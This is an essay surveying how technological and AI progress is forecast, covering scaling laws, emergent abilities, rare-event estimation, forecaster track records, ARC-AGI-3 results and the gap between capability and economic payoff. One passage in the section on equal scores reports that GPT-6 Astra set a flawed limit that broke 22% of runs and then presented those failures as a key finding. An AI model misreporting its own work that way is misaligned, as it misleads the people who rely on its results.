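None of the models above makes an intelligence explosion certain, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be one once a machine could design better machines. Even complete automation of research leads to a slowdown if r is below 1, and r must eventually fall below 1 because computers have physical limits.

The philosopher David Thorstad is one of the best-known sceptics. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places him among critics who think the case for a singularity depends too much on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth, or about what greater intelligence would achieve. This is a fair criticism of Good, who gave no estimate of returns. It has less force against recent work that does estimate them, although the ranges are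 so wide that they hardly refute Thorstad. Sceptics cannot rely on falling research productivity alone, since the figures for chips show both a steep fall and a high r. Their better argument is that fixed computing power, slow experiments or a few tasks that only humans can do will hold back the rest of research.

Those who take acceleration seriously mostly claim only that it is possible. Chan and colleagues argue that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns and that governments should prepare now. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds the evidence inconclusive but considers runaway software growth plausible enough to plan for. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by Cunningham and Whitfill about the paper they wrote with seven other economists, reviews the possible bottlenecks and finds overwhelming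 evidence for none of them. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more hardware, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with a strong record gave 8%.

More data could narrow these ranges considerably. AI companies know how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, but they publish little of this information. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each team improves its software. This test would be hardest to run on the largest models, because each full-scale trial costs as much as training one.

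## Forecasting new capability levels from past data

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to about two years, and chipmakers roughly kept up that pace for decades. They relied on copper wiring, fin-shaped transistors and extreme ultraviolet light, none of which Moore had described. He forecast the number of components without predicting these inventions, by assuming that new inventions would increase it about as fast as earlier ones had.

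Moore's law makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is, because people remember it for having worked and chipmakers used it as a target. A fairer test is to extrapolate trends for many technologies and count how often the forecasts miss.

### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran such a test. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

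y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks in this model are permanent, so if a shortage pushes the price up this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. The more usual method fits a straight line through the whole history and forecasts that the price will return to that line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

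To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average change over the last m years and extend it. The expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from estimating μ from only m years of data, since a small error in the slope matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. Suppose a cost falls by about 10% a year, the yearly shocks are also about 10%, and the forecaster has five years of data. The typical error is then about 11% after one year, a factor of 1.7 after ten years and a factor of 2.7 after twenty. After twenty years the cost should be about 14% of its starting value, so anything from 5% to 37% would be unsurprising. With sixteen years of data, the typical error after twenty years is a factor of about 2.

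Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, solar panels, beer and DNA sequencing, and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement. For the other 53, they made forecasts from each past year using only data from the preceding few years. These looked up to 20 years ahead, and there were 6,391 of them to check. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good years tend to cluster, as do bad ones. After they added one parameter for this, the model fitted the errors well. Beyond about 11 years, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast.

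Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar module prices, for example, used no information about how anyone would make cheaper modules. The price was $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, after falling by about 10% a year since 1980. For 2030, their figures give a median price of about 15 cents, a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.13, and a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper than in 2013. By 2024 manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents, below the median forecast for that year but within its range.

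Adding production data hardly improves cost forecasts. Wright's law ties the fall in cost to the total number of units ever made, while Moore's law ties it to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than Moore's law, and that their errors were usually similar in direction and size.

Dropping the 13 technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used the full history to choose which ones to drop. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone deciding whether to invest in a new technology doesn't yet know whether its cost will fall, as it did for solar panels, or rise, as it did for nuclear power. The method also needs a unit that stays the same over time, such as dollars per watt. Such a unit is hard to find even for television sets,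 since a modern one does much more than an old one. For a new kind of ability, there may be no past values in any unit.

### Scaling laws

AI developers have a unit that has served them well. A language model's error, or loss, measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this error to the model's size, data or computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best known in 2022, based on more than 400 training runs:

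L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and training data.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58, equivalent to choosing blindly among 13 equally likely tokens. Making both 70 times larger takes about 4,900 times as much computing and lowers the predicted loss to 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, equivalent to choosing among 7. The second prediction is an extrapolation, because the model has 70 billion parameters and the runs used to fit the formula stopped at about 16 billion.

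Forecasts like this had some early successes. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But in the same report, OpenAI described a reasoning task on which models had done worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 did well.

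### From error to performance on tasks

People want models for tasks such as fixing programs or proving theorems, and the link from loss to performance on these tasks is weaker. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

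One reason is that a model's average loss can fall because it gets better at predicting common phrases, even if it gets no better at arithmetic. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse, so no single curve fits them all. It trains a neural network to forecast each task from the model's errors on individual tokens and its past scores. Across 66 tasks, these forecasts beat the usual S-shaped curves by 44% on average, but the method still needs a task that somebody has already written down and scored.

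The link between loss and ability is also tighter when models learn from the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work from 2025 which found that such models have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. Developers keep changing the data, partly because better data is one of the main ways to improve a model, so models often don't share the same data when a forecast would be most useful.

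Researchers disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did well, and called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it succeeds in 0.1% of cases. At 80% per digit it succeeds in 11%, at 90% in 35% and at 99% in 90%. Its accuracy on single digits may have risen smoothly while its score stayed near zero and then shot up.

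This explains much of the evidence, but probably not all of it. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when scored with smoother metrics. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes from this and later work that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

Smoother scoring helps a forecaster only if somebody knows which parts of the task to score. Those parts are obvious for the ten-digit number, but they may not be for an ability that nobody has yet, and then the first sign of progress could be the jump itself. The jump may also be what matters, because a ten-digit account number with one wrong digit is useless.

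### The chance of seeing something new

Extrapolating a curve requires a quantity that somebody already measures. A different method estimates the chance of meeting something that nobody has seen at all. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the same Good who later predicted an intelligence explosion, developed it during the Second World War while breaking codes. Their estimate is

chance that the next trial shows a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of trials

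If 30 kinds have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 trials, the chance that the next trial shows a new kind is about 3%. Whichever trial came last would have shown a new kind only if its kind appeared in no other trial, which is true of 30 of the 1,000. If the order of the trials doesn't matter, any of them could equally have come last, and the next trial is in nearly the same position. Unlike the rule Schipper derived for new species, this estimate contains no constants for the agent's own opinions.

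*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound for the estimate that holds whatever the true probabilities are. With 1,000 trials, the true chance is within about 16 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence, so an estimate of 3% rules out only chances above about 19%. With 100,000 trials, the margin is 1.6 points. Typical errors are much smaller than these worst cases. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes a proof that a version of the method does nearly as well as a statistician who knows the full list of probabilities but not which item each belongs to. For common items, though, counting how often each has occurred works better.

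*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the method to explain why models invent facts. Someone's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other birthdays. According to the paper, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a newly trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to estimate how much a model knows but has not yet shown, for example how many mathematical theorems it could name. The method starts by counting the items that came up once, twice, three times and so on. If 30 theorems came up once, 12 twice, 6 three times and 3 four times, then doubling the number of answers should reveal about 30 − 12 + 6 − 3 = 21 more. This sum becomes unstable beyond a doubling, so the paper uses a smoothed version. It then reports the seen knowledge ratio, which is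 the number of items seen divided by the estimated total, seen and unseen. A model that has named 800 theorems and knows an estimated 1,200 it has not yet named scores 40%. The paper extrapolates to a hundred times as many answers as it collected, and extrapolating further lowers the ratio.

The estimate can also be too low. *Forking* (2026) applied it to the chance that a phrase from a model's training data will continue in a way that the data did not contain. The estimate closely tracked how this chance falls as a phrase becomes more common, but was consistently below the true level.

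### Extrapolating the worst case

Extreme value theory models how extreme results are, which Good–Turing ignores, but it does not distinguish between kinds of result. It rests on a theorem from the 1970s, which shows that for most familiar distributions, results above a high enough threshold approximately follow one of three shapes. These are the exponential, Pareto and ceiling tails that also determine how large the next improvement is likely to be. Dutch engineers, for example, fit the shape to the highest floods on record and extend it to decide how high to build a dike against a flood that happens once in 10,000 years, even though they have little more than a century of reliable measurements.

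*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small test to forecast harmful answers after a model's release. A developer may test a model on a few thousand questions and then release it to people who ask billions. For each test question, the paper estimates the probability that the model will give a harmful answer, then extrapolates from the riskiest questions. If one question in 100 has a risk above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a risk above 1 in 1,000, then continuing the pattern gives one question in 10,000 with a risk above 1 in 100. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many questions as the test had used. They assume that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask later, and the paper suggests using past questions or small trial releases to make the test more realistic.

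*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a similar forecast on 7,725 questions. It used about 2,300 of them to predict the worst case among the remaining 5,400 and found the predictions useful. The test was fairly easy, because the questions were 25 paraphrases each of only 309 originals and were split at random. Almost every question in the second group was therefore a paraphrase of one in the first.

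Neither Good–Turing estimation nor extreme value theory gives the value or content of what is new. Good–Turing, like Schipper's rule, counts every new kind the same. Extreme value theory gives a size, but only on a scale chosen in advance, such as the probability of a harmful answer. Both can estimate what one model has not yet shown, but the next model is a different source of results, and a large capability gain makes samples from the old model a poor guide to the new one.

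### How forecasters have done on AI

People can combine trends with other knowledge, such as what companies plan to build. Many forecasts about AI came due in 2025 and 2026, which has made it easier to judge how much this helps.

In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. On three other AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual results a 7% to 20% chance, and the experts gave them 21% to 44%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they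 were not simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a program that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change.

Forecasts over a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey of 421 people taken at the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The starting scores below include those of o3, an OpenAI model whose results came out around the time of the survey.

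| | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

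The median forecast was close on two tests and within 13 points on two more. It was worst on revenue, which turned out to be almost double the forecast. The starting revenue figure was a few months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a current one would have raised the forecast to at most about $19 billion. Even people who expected rapid progress in AI did not foresee how much customers would pay for it.

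In 2026, AI progress again outpaced forecasts. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for predictions of the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time human experts need. The starting point was 1.5 hours. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR measured 3.1 hours for a new model from Anthropic.

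Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checks his own forecasts along with other people's. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. He also thought of progress in percentage points, although at the low end a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

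Mathematical discovery was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. These are seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries.

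Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over its own research, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best model reached 74.5%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Todd puts the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's by the autumn of 2026, which makes *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

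These results are less independent than they look. When AI as a whole speeds up, nearly every forecast about it is wrong in the same direction, so a dozen questions about one year may test little more than whether people foresaw the acceleration. These shared errors also limit how much averaging many forecasters can help.

Forecasts of particular abilities are rarer. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten that the blog made in January, five at about 80% probability and five at about 20%. By mid-August AI had clearly achieved two of the likelier five, finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably achieved a third. Of the less likely five, it had arguably achieved one, a publishable piece of mathematics, but it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. If the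 probabilities were well calibrated, about four of the first group and one of the second should come true by the end of December. They look reasonable so far, although the blog judges that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than it had expected. All ten were things that people can already do, so anyone could describe them in advance and had to forecast only when AI would manage them.

### The case of ARC-AGI-3

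Forecasters have almost no past data on a new test. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts an AI into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The AI has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. Humans could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%.

That spring, people on Manifold, a play-money betting site, began to guess how long this would last. In a small market, *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, they gave a 15% chance that a model would reach 50% before July 2026, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027. In a larger market, *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, they gave a 16% chance that a model would match the human baseline by the end of 2026, though one trader put the chance below 1%.

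On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced a score of 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November, the updated GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reported the 100% score. The traders had given about even odds to a result that arrived almost four months before the deadline. That is a respectable forecast for a test that every model had just failed, though a single case can't show whether 52% was the right probability.

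The second market is harder to judge because the answer depends on the setup. On the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the high score to this surrounding software. The title overstates the software's role, since the adapter supplies memory but no solutions to the games. Still, scores on the two setups differed by 37 points in September, while the new version of the model added fewer than 8 points on the standard setup. A forecast of capability level that doesn't specify the setup can therefore be right on one setup and wrong on the other.

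ARC Prize also changed its scoring scale in April. It began comparing models with the median human player on each level instead of the second-best, and it let unusually efficient play on one level make up for poor play on another. The changes raised scores by only about half a point, but they annoyed traders who had bet under the old rules.

The traders were also unsure which lab would be first. In Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, they gave OpenAI a 32% chance, Anthropic 26% and Google 23%. None of these markets covered how the winning model would play, which ARC Prize could describe only after watching it. GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the pieces and planning its moves.

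## From capability to payoff

In the survey of forecasts for 2025, people predicted most test scores much more accurately than revenue, which depended on what customers thought the new abilities were worth. Such gaps are much older than AI. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg argues that people usually fail to foresee an invention's effects even after they know it works. His examples suggest three reasons. People may not have thought of the main use yet, that use may need another invention that does not exist, or people and institutions may take a long time to adapt.

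### Why people misjudged inventions that worked

Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to be useful where nobody could lay a wire, such as between ships and the shore. He thought his customers would be steamship companies, newspapers and navies sending private messages from one point to another. Broadcasting to large audiences became a far more important use. Marconi understood the technology, but he thought of it as a telegraph without wires, and a telegram has one addressee. When somebody proposed broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons, because only preachers regularly addressed a mass public. Wider uses were conceivable at the time, though, since David Sarnoff, who later ran the radio company RCA, imagined news and music in every home.

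The laser mainly lacked another invention, a glass fibre that could carry its light over long distances. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because light had never mattered to communications. Their view was reasonable for a laser on its own. The glass fibres of the early 1960s lost about 99% of the light within 20 metres, and it took until 1970 for the glass company Corning to make one that lost no more than 99% over a kilometre. Lasers now carry most long-distance calls and data through optical fibres. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, the first fibre-optic one carried 40,000 in 1988, and those of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

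After Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, *The New York Times* reported it in a radio column and suggested that it might improve hearing aids. That forecast was right but far too small, because it left out computing. Computers then used vacuum tubes, and ENIAC had 18,000 of them. Even if each tube lasts ten years on average, a machine with that many loses one about every five hours. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, saw no large market for computers, and Rosenberg thinks he was not necessarily far wrong about the machines he knew. Watson did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become with transistors and, later, integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. His mistake was therefore partly about the level of capability, whereas Marconi's was almost entirely about payoff.

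Electricity shows how slowly people can respond to an invention even when they know what it is for. Power stations with dynamos appeared in the early 1880s, but electric factories took about 40 years to make a clear difference to measured productivity. A steam-powered factory had to place its machines where belts and shafts could reach them. Electric motors removed that restriction, but owners had to redesign the whole factory to benefit, and many had buildings that were still usable. The early adopters were mostly new industries building their first factories anyway. The share of American factories using electric power rose from 25% in 1910 to 75% in 1930.

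Some of these causes of error are harder to allow for than others. A forecaster who can name a missing invention can give it a probability. Suppose a laser is worth 10 without a good fibre and 1,000 with one. Someone who gives the fibre only a 5% chance should value the laser at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5, about six times as much as someone who has never thought of fibres. For slow adoption, forecasters can use base rates from records of how long electricity, railways and computers took to spread. The delay matters because, at a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit that arrives in 40 years is worth only 14% of the same benefit today. Uses that nobody has conceived are the hardest to allow for, because the forecaster can value them only with a guess like v\*.

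### How often old forecasts came true

Nobody can work out an error rate from these stories. Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal" and says he deliberately chose many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. People are especially likely to have underestimated inventions that became important. He also says the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail, so an investor who treated every odd device as the next laser would have lost money. The supersonic airliner Concorde flew as well as its designers had hoped but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. Andrew Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, with computers and wireless telephones among the exceptions.

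Reviews that count the successes in a whole set of forecasts are a better guide. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts in the relevant field did no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This last finding is the best evidence that payoff is harder to forecast than capability, because it doesn't depend on hand-picked examples.

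The other review covers a 1967 list by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included home computers and two-way pocket phones, but also programmed dreams. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than 50 of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 80%, at least 80 should have come true, so Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. But about 80% of their forecasts in computers and communication were correct, a far higher share than in the whole list, probably because computing improved along unusually steady trends.

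That figure counts against Rosenberg's strongest claim, that decision-makers often lack even a slightly informative probability distribution for what a new technology will lead to. Someone in 1967 could apparently predict quite a lot about computers. But most of the predictions on the list are only that something will exist or that people will use it. Kahn and Wiener could correctly predict pocket phones without knowing what they would be worth or that people would mostly use them for things other than calls.

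### Equal scores and unequal work

AI developers measure capability levels far more carefully than Marconi could, but forecasts of payoff based on those measurements can still be far off. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work and graded the results by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, but Fable averaged 82% on these tasks and Astra 65%. Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

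An earlier round of the same test would not have helped anyone predict this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the previous versions of the two models tied at 65% in October. Some of the later 17-point gap may be due to chance, since the October round had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, and November's was probably not much larger. But other tests also suggest that the two models have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the earlier Astra was 2 points ahead of the earlier Fable on the overall index but 3 points behind on software.

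The order is reversed on a different selection of valuable work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, use 206 tasks from fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first, although they consider it bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes its lead over Fable 5.2 as substantial and its gains as mostly in science. He also finds that it can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. A biology laboratory and a research group that writes reports could therefore see the same index score and get very different payoffs.

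Payoff also need not rise in proportion to quality. Suppose a report takes an employee 10 hours to write. If an AI writes a draft, the employee needs 3 hours to check it and then has to redo whatever is wrong. With a fraction q of the work acceptable, the saving in hours is

10 − 3 − 10 × (1 − q) = 10q − 3

A draft that is 30% acceptable saves no time, one that is 65% acceptable saves 3.5 hours, and one that is 82% acceptable saves 5.2. Once the AI is reliable enough that nobody has to check its work, the saving jumps to the full 10 hours. Mediocre drafts probably save less than these figures suggest, because Hong and colleagues suspect that the models mostly got the easier parts right. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employee who missed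 that mistake would have been better off without the draft. But one simple chart-making task has already crossed that threshold. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it.

The same threshold applies to paid freelance work, which a client either accepts or rejects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects on which human judges rated an AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, partly because of a better scaffold. The share is still small, but it has grown more than sixfold, and a forecaster extrapolating from years of near-zero results would not have predicted that increase.

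A score can also be high for a reason that makes the ability useless. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and an alarm has little value if it mostly goes off after treatment has started.

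### Whether AI could supply what is missing

If payoff depends on other inventions and on slow institutions, AI's effects could lag far behind its abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this. They think AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. If discovery takes four years and testing takes eight, making discovery instant only cuts the total from twelve years to eight. They also note that AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

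The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable AI could itself supply whatever else a new capability needs to become useful. An AI that was good at research in general could look for the complementary inventions, and could write the software and train the staff that an organisation needs to use them, whereas a dynamo could not redesign a factory and a laser could not invent optical fibre. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, argues that AI may be very different from the technologies with which they compare it. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck "technological determinism" and attribute it to many heads of AI companies, some of whom predict a century of progress within a few years. But the opposing view requires only that AI speeds up the slowest remaining steps along with the others,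 not that it is all-powerful.

Some of those steps are hard to speed up with intelligence. A trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years takes five years. An AI might discover an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, which would allow shorter trials, but somebody has to follow patients until the outcome is known to confirm that the sign works. This may be quick if enough old records exist, though they may not help much if the drug works in a new way. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing, so the two sides disagree more about whether this will happen without deliberate reform than about what is possible.

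The history of electricity supports both sides. Established factories adopted electric power slowly, which fits the argument about organisations, but new industries adopted it early because they had no old buildings to protect. New companies built around AI could similarly avoid the habits of old ones. This could happen fast in software, where anyone may start a company and sell its product, but it is much harder in medicine or law, where newcomers need permission. The unexpectedly high revenue of AI companies in 2025 is some evidence that customers can adapt faster than people expect. It is weaker evidence of benefits, since a firm may pay for AI long before it learns to use it well. A single delay seems unlikely to fit the whole economy, so a forecast of payoff should probably treat each sector separately.

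### One goal or many

Forecasting is much easier for the puzzle-solving program than for a society. Its goal determines in advance what counts as a use, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to change its method. It may still lack a complement, such as the extra memory that a faster method needs, but it can often check for that. For such a program, a good forecast of level on the right task is nearly a forecast of payoff. In the strategy game Slay the Spire, for example, the share of games won measures both level and payoff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty, and that GPT-6 Astra won 98%.

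A goal with a maximum also limits what an unknown gain can be worth. A system that wins 98% of its games can gain at most 2 percentage points from any improvement, including one that rests on ideas it cannot conceive. If it would have to give up more than 2 points to search for an improvement, it can decline to search without estimating anything else. The best model won only 20% of its games at the hardest difficulty, so the limit there is 80 points, which rules out far fewer searches. A goal without a maximum, such as solving as many puzzles as possible, sets no such limit unless time or the supply of puzzles runs out.

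The steam engine shows how much a forecast based on a narrow goal can leave out. Its inventors built it to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people saw it only as a pump. From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall published monthly figures for how much water each engine lifted per bushel of coal. An owner who expected an engine to lift twice as much per bushel could forecast the payoff well, because pumping would take half the coal. But that forecast would have been a poor estimate of what steam was worth to Britain, because it left out textile mills, railways and steamships. Even a complete list of these uses would not have settled how to add up their value, because they affected people with conflicting interests, such as passengers and canal owners.

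A society has the advantage of drawing on many inventions at once. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year on average since the late nineteenth century, through electricity, radio, transistors and lasers. As with Moore's law, someone who extended that trend in 1900 would have forecast income in 2000 fairly well. But they could not have used the trend to predict how much of the growth would come from any one invention, which they would need to know to decide whether that invention was worth its cost.

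## Mathematical limits on predicting one's own improvements

A system that forecasts its own improvement is part of what it forecasts, whereas someone who forecasts the price of solar panels hardly affects that price. Making the forecast takes the system time and may change the result. Philosophers and mathematicians have proved that such a system cannot know everything about its own future, however much data it has. But these proofs mostly rule out perfect prediction, which a system rarely needs when deciding whether to seek a gain.

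The formal argument that Popper mentioned in *The Poverty of Historicism* goes back to a 1950 paper on indeterminism in physics. Popper imagined a calculating machine that is given the laws of physics, and asked whether it could predict all of its own future predictions. To find out exactly what it will have calculated by Friday, the machine may have to do the same calculations, in which case it won't have the answer before Friday. It also needs a complete description of its present state, but storing that description changes the state and immediately makes the description out of date. According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper claimed that nobody can completely predict the growth of knowledge from within the world. This does not rule out partial predictions, or complete ones by an observer outside the world.

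Takács's stronger conclusion, that determinism contradicts itself, doesn't seem to follow. A chess program with fixed settings may always play the same move in the same position, even if no part of it can predict the move before the calculation ends. A faster computer running the same program could predict it.

Diagonalisation, a construction from logic, makes the limit exact. For any predictor, it builds a sequence in which each entry is the opposite of what the predictor guesses. Suppose a predictor has to guess the next digit in a row of 0s and 1s, and always guesses the digit that has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so the first digit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second digit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 and the third digit is 1. The row continues 101010…, and the predictor is wrong every time, even though the pattern is simple. Legg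 (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that guessing at random doesn't help, because the row can always continue with the digit that the predictor rates less likely, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

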